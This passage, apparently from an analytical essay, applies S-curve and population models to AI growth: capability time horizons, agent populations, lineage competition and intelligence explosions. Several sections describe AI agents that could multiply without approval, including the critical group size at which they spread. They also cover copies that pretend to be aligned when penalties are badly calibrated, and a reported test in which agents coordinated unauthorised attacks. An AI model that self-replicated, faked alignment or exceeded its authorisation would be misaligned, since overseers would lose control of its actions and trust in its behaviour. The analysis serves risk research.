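| Separate lines for reasoning models and for others | Yes, if the second line is flatter |
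| A line with at most one bend | Yes, if it bends downwards |
| Log-augmented line, quadratic, power law, exponential, hyperbola | No, they can only speed up or stay straight |

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't focused on, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

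None of the eight curves levels off. The study is good evidence that growth had sped up by April 2026 rather than slowed, because the bent line and the separate lines could have picked up a slowdown and didn't. It can't show that a logistic curve would have predicted worse, since Epoch AI never entered one. A forecaster could add it as a ninth candidate, written for the logarithm of the time horizon:

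ln h = ln K − ln(1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

The S-curve might well tie with the straight line, because the two are almost the same over six months if the ceiling K is high enough. But with this test, no one could present a low ceiling as a finding just because it fitted past data.

The faster growth of reasoning models doesn't show whether Ge and colleagues or METR is right either, because a technology on the steep part of its own S-curve would show the same growth.

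### Do equal multiples mean equal progress?

All these comparisons treat a doubling from 5 to 10 minutes as the same amount of progress as one from 5 to 10 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In METR's formula, a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data.

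Difficulty for AI rose roughly in a straight line across most task lengths, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper's two models also predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was in predictions for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era.

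This casts more doubt on the time horizon as a measure than on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human working time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale, so METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of task length.

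The larger worry for S-curve forecasts is that difficulty may not keep rising in the same straight line above 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should. If difficulty rose steeply between one week and one month of work, perhaps because such projects depend on remembering many earlier decisions, the time horizon would almost stop growing even though ability continued to rise at the old rate. On METR's chart, this would look like the top of an S-curve. If difficulty instead stayed flat over some range of task lengths, the time horizon would suddenly leap.

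METR warns against reading too much into its numbers. It had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the new suite and estimated the rest. In the note on modelling choices, METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Its estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

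The logistic formula can also lower a model's estimated time horizon when its results improve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, said he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He still stood by the growth rate, because the measurements span so many orders of magnitude that a twofold error in any one of them hardly changes the slope. This argument holds for the trend since 2019, but it is weaker for a bend in the last year or two, which would depend on measurements of a few models near the upper limit of the task suite.

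He also cautioned that time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If those shorter horizons grew as fast as the ones for software, they would trail by five to seven doublings, or about three to four years at one doubling every 207 days. Kwa also wrote that doubling a time horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

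## Modelling AI agents that compete for compute

The number of agents running at once, unlike a test score or a time horizon, can grow much like the number of rabbits on the fenced range. A forecaster can treat running agents as a population and count how many start and how many stop. The right model depends on who starts the agents.

### Agents that companies deploy

Companies start nearly all of today's agents, so the number of agents depends on budgets and demand. Suppose the hardware for one agent costs $10,000 and the agent earns $5,000 a year after running costs. If its owner spends all of that on more hardware, each agent pays for half of another agent every year, and the growth rate r is 0.5 per year. As chips become scarce, their price rises and the same earnings buy fewer agents, so growth per agent falls, as it does in the logistic equation.

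Many agents don't pay for themselves yet. According to Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent*, Meta offers its agent Muse for free but launched it only in the United States because, in chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's words, it is "very compute-intensive to run". OpenAI restricts its Dots agent to customers who pay at least $100 a month. The number of free agents depends on how much compute a company is willing to give away. If Meta added the same number of chips every quarter, its number of free agents would grow linearly.

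Demand may also run out before compute does. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware that companies can build over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Those agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. If customers don't have that much work for them, demand would set a lower ceiling on the number of agents than the supply of chips does.

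A budget also limits agents less strictly than a stock of chips does. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey in which 21% of enterprises had no way to stop an agent's runaway spending in real time. The number of agents can therefore overshoot what their owners meant to pay for, at least until the owners get the bill.

### Agents that could add agents themselves

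An agent that obtained compute and started more agents without anyone's approval would be more like a rabbit. The evidence that this could happen is indirect. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, point out that researchers have recently observed AI agents with strong hacking skills, groups of agents that do better as they get larger, and groups that pursue harmful goals together. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test used a message board to coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems, but OpenAI had started those agents and could stop them. Researchers have also tested in controlled settings whether models can copy themselves. Nobody has observed a population of agents that keeps growing by itself, and Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a prediction.

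### Additions against losses

Their model compares the agents that a population adds with the agents it loses:

τ dN/dt = N(κp − μ)

N is the number of agents and τ is the average length of one attempt to add more. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success adds κ new agents for every existing one. Over the same period τ, the population loses a fraction μ of its agents, for instance because they exhaust their budgets or someone shuts them down. An agent counts only if it can help add more agents, and a controller with several subagents counts as one if they act as one system.

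If the agents work alone, p doesn't depend on the size of the population. The population grows exponentially when p is above μ/κ, the break-even chance of success, and shrinks when p is below it. The starting number of agents doesn't affect whether the population grows or shrinks.

Collaboration changes this because p then rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching sequences of steps. They assume that searching slightly deeper always resolves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail:

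dp/dd = ρ(1 − p)

Here d is the depth of the search and ρ measures how much extra depth helps, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth. But each extra level multiplies the work by a branching factor B, so depth grows only with the logarithm of the work. Putting the two together, and assuming that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work, gives:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

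N₀ is a group size that someone has tested, p₀ is its success rate, and β = ρ/ln B is the collaboration gain. Doubling the group multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to the break-even chance and solving for N gives the critical population:

N_crit = N₀ ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds with probability 0.10, the break-even probability is 0.20 and β is 0.035. To break even, the group's chance of failure has to fall from 0.9 to 0.8, a factor of 1.125. Raising 1.125 to the power 1/0.035 gives 28.9, so the group has to be 28.9 times larger, or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink, although a population of 500 copies of the same agent would start to grow.

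### How firm is the number 463?

Crawley and Tanaka chose these parameters to illustrate the effect and don't claim that any real system has them. The threshold is very sensitive to them because the formula raises the ratio of failure rates to the power 1/β, which is about 29. With a break-even chance of 0.15 instead of 0.20, the threshold is 82 agents, and with 0.25 it is about 2,900.

The collaboration gain is nearly as troublesome. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, a cybersecurity benchmark, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how long the model reasoned. With the rest of the example unchanged, the threshold is about 1,780 agents at the lowest value and 88 at the highest. Each fit uses only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can add more agents.

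The assumption about useful work may fail too. If all the agents depend on one communication channel, their combined work levels off as the group grows. In a version of the model with this bottleneck, the threshold rises to about 550, and no population can grow if β is below 0.026. In another version, agents in large groups get in each other's way and do less work in total, so only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

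The assumption of a constant loss rate is also weak, since a large population is presumably easier to notice than a small one. In the example, the chance of success rises only from 0.20 at 463 agents to 0.28 at 10,000. If the loss rate rose by more than about 40% over the same range, growth would stop before the population reached 10,000. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that the loss rate could depend on N but don't work out this case.

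Their practical recommendation still holds despite these doubts. Laboratories could raise the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment and measure p(N) as they go, which would replace the extrapolation with data. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

### The Allee effect

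Ecologists had found such thresholds long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1932 Allee and Bowen reported that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. An Allee effect occurs when growth per member rises with numbers while the population is small. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* distinguishes a strong form, in which populations below a threshold shrink, from a weak form, in which small populations still grow, but slowly. Crawley and Tanaka's model, with its critical population, has a strong Allee effect.

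This contradicts the logistic premise that growth per member is highest when the niche is nearly empty. After a disaster, a few survivors are enough to refill the niche under logistic growth, but they die out under a strong Allee effect. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* describes the threshold as an unstable equilibrium. A population exactly at the threshold would stay there, but any small change in its size sends it towards extinction or towards persistence at a higher density.

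The worst consequence for forecasters is that they get no warning. When growth is logistic, they can estimate the growth rate r from early data. Below an Allee threshold there is no early growth to fit, and a series of shrinking test populations looks like good evidence that the agents can't spread, even though a larger population could.

The gypsy moth study describes Allee effects as "exceedingly poorly documented" in the field, mainly because animals in sparse populations are hard to find. Experimenters can choose how many AI agents to run, so the effect should be easier to confirm or rule out in AI than in moths.

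### Adding a limited supply of compute

Crawley and Tanaka assume that compute doesn't become scarce, so a population that passes the threshold keeps growing. They note that with scarcity κ should depend on N, but they don't propose a formula. The simplest choice, which is an extension and not part of their paper, is to multiply the additions by the crowding term from the logistic equation:

τ dN/dt = N(κ p(N)(1 − N/K) − μ)

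K is now the number of agents that the available compute could run. The population grows only when p(N)(1 − N/K) exceeds the break-even chance of 0.20. The table gives this product for the example's parameters.

| Agents (N) | Unlimited compute | K = 100,000 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 463 | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.191 |
| 1,085 | 0.223 | 0.221 | 0.199 |
| 8,400 | 0.277 | 0.254 | 0.044 |
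| 36,100 | 0.313 | 0.200 | – |

With K = 10,000, the population shrinks at every size. The product peaks where β(1 − p)(K − N) = pN, at about 1,085 agents. Its value there is 0.1992, just short of the 0.20 needed for growth. Collaboration raises the success rate so slowly that a group large enough to succeed often has already used too much of the compute. Growth becomes possible only when K exceeds about 10,320, more than 22 times the original threshold.

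With K = 100,000, the product passes 0.20 at about 480 agents and falls below it again at about 36,000. A population that starts below 480 dies out, while one that starts above 480 grows or shrinks to about 36,000. It settles at 36% of K because agents keep disappearing, and at that size additions only just replace them. K is now the number of places rather than the level at which growth ends.

The path from 480 to 36,000 agents looks roughly like an S, but a logistic curve fitted to its early part would give a poor forecast. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2. At 600 agents, the population grows by 0.6% per attempt and needs about 116 attempts to double. At 8,400 agents, it grows by 5.4% per attempt and doubles in 13. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* describes the same hump-shaped pattern, in which growth per member first rises with density and then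 falls. Growth per member can only fall on a logistic curve, so a forecaster who fitted one at 600 agents would expect far slower growth than what followed. The forecaster could catch the mistake with Yule's 1925 test as soon as the percentage growth rate started rising.

Both values of K are round numbers chosen to show the two outcomes. Agents acting without permission could reach only a small, unknown share of the world's compute, and defenders who noticed them would probably shrink that share.

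### When agents want the same thing at once

The crowding term assumes that growth slows smoothly as agents use up a resource. But agents can also overload a resource by all trying to use it at once. Johnson (2026) studied this in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, using seven agents that shared a resource with room for only C of them, where C ranged from 1 to 6. The agents used small language models of the kind that might run offline in a car or a hospital monitor.

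In each round, an agent's model received the number of agents that had tried to use the resource in each recent round and predicted the next number. A program used this prediction to set the agent's chance of trying. If no more than C agents tried, each of them scored a point and the others lost one. If more than C tried, the resource was overloaded, and the agents that had not tried scored instead. The agents were not given C or the number of other agents.

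Johnson compared five versions. In the simplest, the agents only flipped weighted coins. Three others added learning by trial and error, a mixture of different models, or both. The most sophisticated version also let agents sense each other and form groups. Johnson ran each of the three versions with mixed models 20 times at every capacity, with 500 rounds per run.

The best version depended on the ratio of capacity to population, C/N. Below about 0.5, the coin-flippers caused the fewest overloads. Above about 0.6, the two most sophisticated versions almost eliminated overloads. The crossover stayed near 0.5 with 11 and 15 agents.

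Johnson explains this by the size of the groups. In the most sophisticated version, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, one following the models' predictions and the other doing the opposite, with one agent left over. Three agents fit into a capacity of four but overload a capacity of two. The groups still caused smaller swings in demand than a single herd of seven would have. Johnson measures these swings by adding the squares of the group sizes, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for the split and 7² = 49 for the herd. Letting agents form groups therefore reduced overloads when the resource was scarce and slightly increased them when it was plentiful.

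When the resource had room for only one agent, the most sophisticated version overloaded it 91.5% of the time, yet the agents that followed their models' predictions won 84.2% of the time. They must have won mostly by not using the resource, since an agent can't win by using it when it is overloaded. Winning in this game is therefore a poor proxy for population growth, which requires agents to get compute.

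The comparison also favours the coin-flippers, because Johnson set their chance of trying to C/N, which gave them information that the other agents lacked. Even then, a simple calculation shows that seven such agents overload a capacity of two in 32% of rounds and a capacity of five in 36%. Since these rates are similar, the coin-flippers look good under scarcity and bad under abundance because the other agents improve as capacity grows.

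The number of agents never changes in this experiment, so it can't test a growth curve. It does suggest that if a company keeps adding agents to a fixed resource, a design that worked well for a small fleet could start to cause overloads once the number of agents passes twice the capacity and C/N falls below 0.5. The result applies best to devices that have no central coordinator. A data centre can queue requests, which prevents most of these collisions but makes waits longer.

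### Lineages that depend on people

So far we have assumed that all agents in a population are alike. In practice, families of models compete for compute, and some may spread faster than others. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask which families win when they all need human help to recover from failures. They use the term "lineage" for a family whose copies share a design and infrastructure.

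The model divides time into generations, each lasting one cycle of training and deployment. In a normal generation, every copy earns enough to pay for m copies in the next one. With probability q, a shock such as a failure of shared hardware hits the whole lineage at once. The number of surviving copies then depends on the lineage's own capacity to recover, h_A, and on human help, h_H.

A copy can spend a fraction c of its resources on work that benefits people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or it can spend everything on its own growth. In a lineage where a share f of the copies is aligned, people help each aligned copy with probability s and each of the others with probability 1 − s. With slightly simplified symbols, the lineage's average growth rate per generation is:

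G = q ln(h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f(2s − 1)h_H) + (1 − q) ln(m(1 − cf))

The first term covers shocks and the second covers normal generations. Raising f improves recovery after a shock but slows growth the rest of the time.

#### Why the equation averages logarithms

Populations grow by multiplication, so when every member shares the same luck, the average logarithm of population size indicates whether a typical population will grow or shrink. The average size can suggest a very different trend.

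In Crawley and Tanaka's example, κ is 1 and μ is 0.2. Suppose each joint attempt succeeds or fails for the whole population. At the break-even chance of 0.20, the population grows by 80% in one round out of five and shrinks by 20% in the other four. The average stays level, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. But a typical run of five rounds multiplies the population by 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 0.74. The average logarithm of the population rises only if the chance of success exceeds 0.275, which raises the threshold from 463 agents to about 7,800. The gap between the two thresholds narrows if each success adds fewer agents and fewer are lost each round.

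#### The main thresholds

The simplest case has perfectly targeted help (s = 1) and a lineage that can't recover alone (h_A = 0). The growth rate is then q ln(f h_H) + (1 − q) ln(m(1 − cf)). Setting its derivative with respect to f to zero gives the maximum at f = q/c. If shocks hit 2% of generations and aligned work takes 10% of a copy's resources, the fastest-growing lineage has 20% aligned copies. A lineage with no aligned copies would die out at the first shock, and one with more than 20% would grow more slowly between shocks.

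Alignment works here as insurance, and it loses its value if a lineage can get the same protection without paying for it:

| What removes the advantage of alignment | Threshold | With q = 0.02 and c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| The lineage recovers by itself, even if people target their help perfectly | h_A/h_H at or above q/((1 − q)c) | 0.20 |
| People often help the wrong copies, even if the lineage can't recover alone | s at or below ((1 − q)c + q)/((1 − q)c + 2q) | 0.86 |

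In this example, competition eliminates alignment once a lineage's own capacity to recover reaches a fifth of what people provide. Lo and Zhao call these thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because researchers can't yet measure most of the inputs.

Partial alignment may not be enough to protect people. Lo and Zhao add a human population that aligned copies help and other copies harm. If the help and harm per copy are equally strong, and AI's influence grows without limit as its population grows, more than half of the copies have to be aligned. If the share is lower and the AI population can outgrow people without their help, human numbers fall to zero in the model. If the AI lineage needs people's help to recover from shocks, it collapses before people disappear, because a shrinking human population gives it less help after each shock.

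In between, the outcome can depend on chance. In one set of simulations, human help grows with the human population and rewards aligned behaviour. In 52% of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, each with its own random sequence of shocks, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations. *Ecological theory of mutualism* describes similar thresholds in nature, where a species declines if its partner is too rare to support it.

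#### What this shares with the logistic curve

When human help per copy is constant, growth per copy in Lo and Zhao's model doesn't depend on the number of copies, N, so the number grows exponentially with occasional setbacks. Crowding reduces growth per copy, as in a logistic curve, only when they assume that people can give a fixed total amount of help, H, so that each copy gets H/N.

The growth rate doesn't have to fall to zero, though. A lineage that can recover on its own always grows at an average rate of at least q ln h_A + (1 − q) ln m. With q = 0.05, h_A = 0.5 and m = 1.5, this minimum is 0.35, so the population grows by at least 42% in a typical generation, however large it already is. The population therefore has no upper limit, and alignment disappears as human help per copy shrinks.

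If the lineage can't recover alone, the equation does produce a limit, but of a different type. Writing the human help as H/N adds −q ln N to the growth rate, and collecting the constants into K leaves:

G = q ln(K/N)

This is the growth per member of a Gompertz curve, with q in place of b. It describes only the average logarithm of the population over many possible histories. In any single history, the population grows exponentially, often far past K, until a shock cuts it to the number that people can restore. A forecaster who saw only the years between two shocks would therefore find no sign of a limit. If shocks come once in 20 generations on average and the population grows by 42.5% in each normal generation, K is about 840 times the number that people can restore.

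The equations also leave out the scarcity that makes lineages compete. Lo and Zhao say that AI systems compete for compute, but in the model m stays the same however many copies are running. Multiplying m by (1 − N/K), where K is now the compute limit, would prevent unlimited growth. It wouldn't change the best share of aligned copies at a given level of human help, because m multiplies the growth of aligned and other copies equally and drops out of the calculation. A low enough compute limit could preserve alignment by stopping population growth before human help is spread too thinly.

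Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to conclude that if AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, alignment lasts only while developers, monitors or customers reliably penalise the misaligned ones. Lo and Zhao find that the size of the penalty also matters. In their example, aligned work reduces a copy's growth by 10%, pretending to be aligned reduces it by 15%, and human evaluators misjudge one copy in ten. A 10% cut to the growth of copies that look misaligned is too weak to change anything, while a 30% cut favours honest alignment. A 90% cut makes pretending the best strategy, because honest copies lose too much growth to the occasional mistaken penalty.

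## When AI growth raises its own ceiling

The most serious theoretical objection to forecasting AI with S-curves is that AI may raise its own ceiling. Unlike rabbits, which can't grow more grass, AI can help people make more chips. The S-curve models so far either take the ceiling as given or let it rise for outside reasons, such as investment in chip factories. But if AI earns the money for new chips, speeds up their production, improves its own software and creates new demand, the ceiling depends on how much AI there already is. Growth might then never slow down in the way the logistic equation requires.

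80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an example for hardware. A chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of a human knowledge worker might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Those earnings could pay for more chips, and the AI workers could help produce them faster.

### A ceiling that depends on the population

The simplest way to represent this is to let the ceiling rise with a power of the population:

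K = cN^a

Here a is the percentage by which the ceiling rises when the population grows by 1%, and c sets its starting level. The logistic equation becomes:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N^(1−a)/c)

When a is zero, this is the ordinary logistic equation. When a is between 0 and 1, the ceiling keeps rising but the population eventually catches up with it, and growth ends at:

N = c^(1/(1−a))

When a is exactly 1, the ceiling is always c times the population, so the free share of the niche never changes. If c is above 1, the population grows exponentially forever at the rate r(1 − 1/c).

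In the table, today's population is 1, today's ceiling is 10 (so c = 10) and r is 1 per year.

| a | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Final population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 79 | 4,500 | 3.5 million | 10 billion |
| 1 | 90 | 8,100 | 66 million | No limit |

With moderate feedback, growth therefore still follows an S-curve, but with a higher ceiling. When a is 0.9, the ceiling is ten billion times today's population, and after five years the population is only 12% smaller than it would be with no limit. Feedback also changes the curve's shape. Growth is fastest at 50% of the final level when a is 0, at 44% when a is 0.5, and at 39% when a is 0.9, close to the 37% of a Gompertz curve.

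The value of *a* is hard to measure by comparing the growth of AI use with the growth of the chip supply, because both also grow for outside reasons. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI laboratories still get most of their budgets from investors rather than from revenue.

Even if a were above 1, this population wouldn't grow faster than exponentially. Raising the ceiling only keeps it from slowing growth, and growth per member still can't exceed r. For faster growth, r itself has to rise as the population grows.

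### Growth that would reach infinity

The standard equation for such growth is:

dN/dt = bN^(1+s)

where b and s are positive constants. Growth per member is bN^s, so it rises with the population. Starting from N₀, the solution is:

N(t) = N₀ (1 − t/T)^(−1/s), with T = 1/(s b N₀^s)

The population becomes infinite at time T. Each doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long as the one before. If s = 1 and the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

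No real population becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true at some point before T. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of world population going back about two thousand years. Their curve becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. But the percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. A forecaster can be certain that such a curve will fail without knowing when, and the population could double many times before it does.

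### The software intelligence explosion

Most arguments for faster-than-exponential growth in AI concern software, because better software can make AI more capable without new chips. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues describe an "intelligence explosion" as a runaway cycle of self-improvement in which each generation of machines arrives more quickly than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this could happen with a fixed amount of hardware.

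Forethought, a research organisation, starts its analysis at the point when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. A company with enough compute to train a leading model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years this could be many millions. Forethought estimates that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. It suggests that with so many extra researchers, the doubling time might fall to a month or two.

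What happens next depends on whether research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows. In Forethought's illustration, an AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. The table compares two cases, one where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one where it takes 1.5 times as many.

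| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

When the papers triple, progress slows to a halt. When they increase by 50%, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the model reaches infinity after eight months.

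Forethought summarises this with the return to research, here called q, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/q − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if q is above 1. This is the equation for infinite growth again, with s = 1 − 1/q.

#### The evidence for a return above 1

Since q describes research in general, a forecaster can estimate it from human research. Forethought relies mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The median estimate of q was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for four other areas were 0.8 (computer chess), 1.1 (linear programming), 1.6 (the data efficiency of reinforcement learning) and 3.5 (solvers for logic problems).

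If the first doubling takes a month, the projection reaches infinity in about five and a half months with a q of 1.4 and in three months with a q of 2.4, while with a q of 0.8 progress slows from the start. The evidence therefore favours acceleration but doesn't rule out a slowdown. Even with a slowdown, the gains could be large. With a q of 0.7 and the same first doubling time, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

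These estimates may be too high, because as the number of researchers grew, they also had more compute for experiments every year. If the compute produced some of the progress, counting only people exaggerates what extra researchers, human or artificial, can achieve.

#### Compute, scale and time

The compute objection becomes stronger once AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would have to wait to test their ideas. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

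This reply works only if small, cheap experiments show what will succeed in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones, and they illustrate an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing because compute has become the ceiling again.

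Attempts to measure how well research labour can replace compute have been inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for experiments that could settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory give its teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

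Diminishing returns can also set in suddenly when AI improves only part of the process. Suppose a model needs two computations and the resources they use add up, so that overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If both parts start at 2, overall efficiency is 1. Making the second part 100 times more efficient raises overall efficiency to only 1.98, and no further improvement to that part can raise it above 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Measured over time, it could look just like an S-curve, with its ceiling set by the part that AI didn't improve.

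Finally, each turn of the loop takes time, since developers need months to train a new model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless this generation time rapidly approaches zero. He also notes that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, if each generation took three months and successive generations multiplied ability by 2, 4, 8 and so on, ability would rise about a thousandfold in the first year and more than 60 million times in the second, but it would still be finite on every date. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the delay, the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research as separate quantities.

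The objections based on scale and time make infinite growth unlikely, but they do less to rule out an acceleration lasting several doublings, which is enough to ruin a logistic forecast.

### Modis against Kurzweil

Modis argued against runaway growth before large language models existed. He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* forecast that accelerating technology would transform human life by about 2045. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) claims that exponential growth in nature is always the early stage of an S-curve.

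Modis also estimates how much growth is left. He thinks most people can tell a logistic curve from an exponential once the logistic has reached 13% of its ceiling, when about sevenfold growth remains. He adds that a process can't seriously affect society until it has reached about 10% of its ceiling, just as rabbits can still eat a seedling that is below a tenth of the tree's final height. If so, anything that already affects society seriously can grow only about tenfold more, though his own examples allow up to 14-fold.

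The weak step is the 10% rule, which computer chips contradict. Intel's largest processors had about 3 billion transistors around 2012, and Modis expected the number to rise less than eightfold from there, which puts the ceiling at no more than about 25 billion. Intel's Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million transistors, about 0.01% of that ceiling, yet personal computers were already changing offices all over the world.

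#### One paradigm after another

In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil described technological progress as a cascade of S-curves, one for each paradigm. For example, transistors took over when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends will eventually end, but so long after the singularity that the limit is irrelevant.

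Modis answers that the small S-curves in a cascade together form one large S-curve, which also levels off. He gives the examples of the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four waves over three centuries, and the Italian railways, which grew in three waves. Both had an obvious limit from the start, set by the number of stable elements and the size of Italy. These examples don't show that computing or intelligence has a similar limit.

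His theory does provide a test for one. New products should replace each other most slowly around the midpoint of the large curve, and faster and faster as the curve nears its ceiling. Modis applied this to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor arrived, and the next two versions had shorter lives, so he estimated that Windows technology would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012 and finished by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP, which by his method puts the midpoint over a decade later.

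Other forecasts in the same chapter also failed:

| Subject | Modis's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users outside the US and EU | A ceiling of 33% of people within ten years | About two-thirds of the world's population was online by 2022 |
| American GDP | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | About 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, up from 1.8% over the previous twelve years |
| Transistors per Intel processor | Less than eightfold growth, to about 25 billion at most | Nvidia's H100 graphics chip of 2022 has 80 billion |

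Modis could object to the last comparison, since a graphics chip is a different kind of chip from an Intel processor. Kurzweil would say that this is his point. The GDP forecast may also prove right over a longer period, because American growth is still slower than it was for most of the twentieth century. Modis did expect a second wave of internet growth in poorer countries, but only after about a decade of slow growth.

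Kurzweil could still be wrong, because a cascade can stop, as it has for the airspeed record. A forecaster who assumes there will always be a successor can explain away any plateau as a pause, so the claim needs a date by which the next paradigm must appear.

To predict when the next milestones would come, Modis collected 302 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, grouped them into 28 and measured the time between them. A logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033. An exponential fit put it in 2009, with others in 2015, 2018 and 2020 and infinitely many by about 2022. The exponential forecast was clearly wrong. The logistic one is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as a milestone. If the arrival of capable chatbots in 2022 was as important as the internet, the forecast was eleven years late. Modis himself lists weaknesses in the data,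 including one timeline that he had guessed, and suggests that recent milestones may only seem more frequent because people remember them better.

The refuted exponential also differs somewhat from Kurzweil's position. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil rejects a critic's extension of his own milestone chart. He uses "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which people can't see, and he doesn't forecast infinite growth at a particular date.

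Finally, Modis argues that society restrains growth that becomes too fast, often without anyone planning it, and cites the opposition to nuclear power in the 1980s. AI shows signs of this too. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Such resistance can slow growth, but forecasters can't get a value for K from it.

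### Is the loop sustaining itself?

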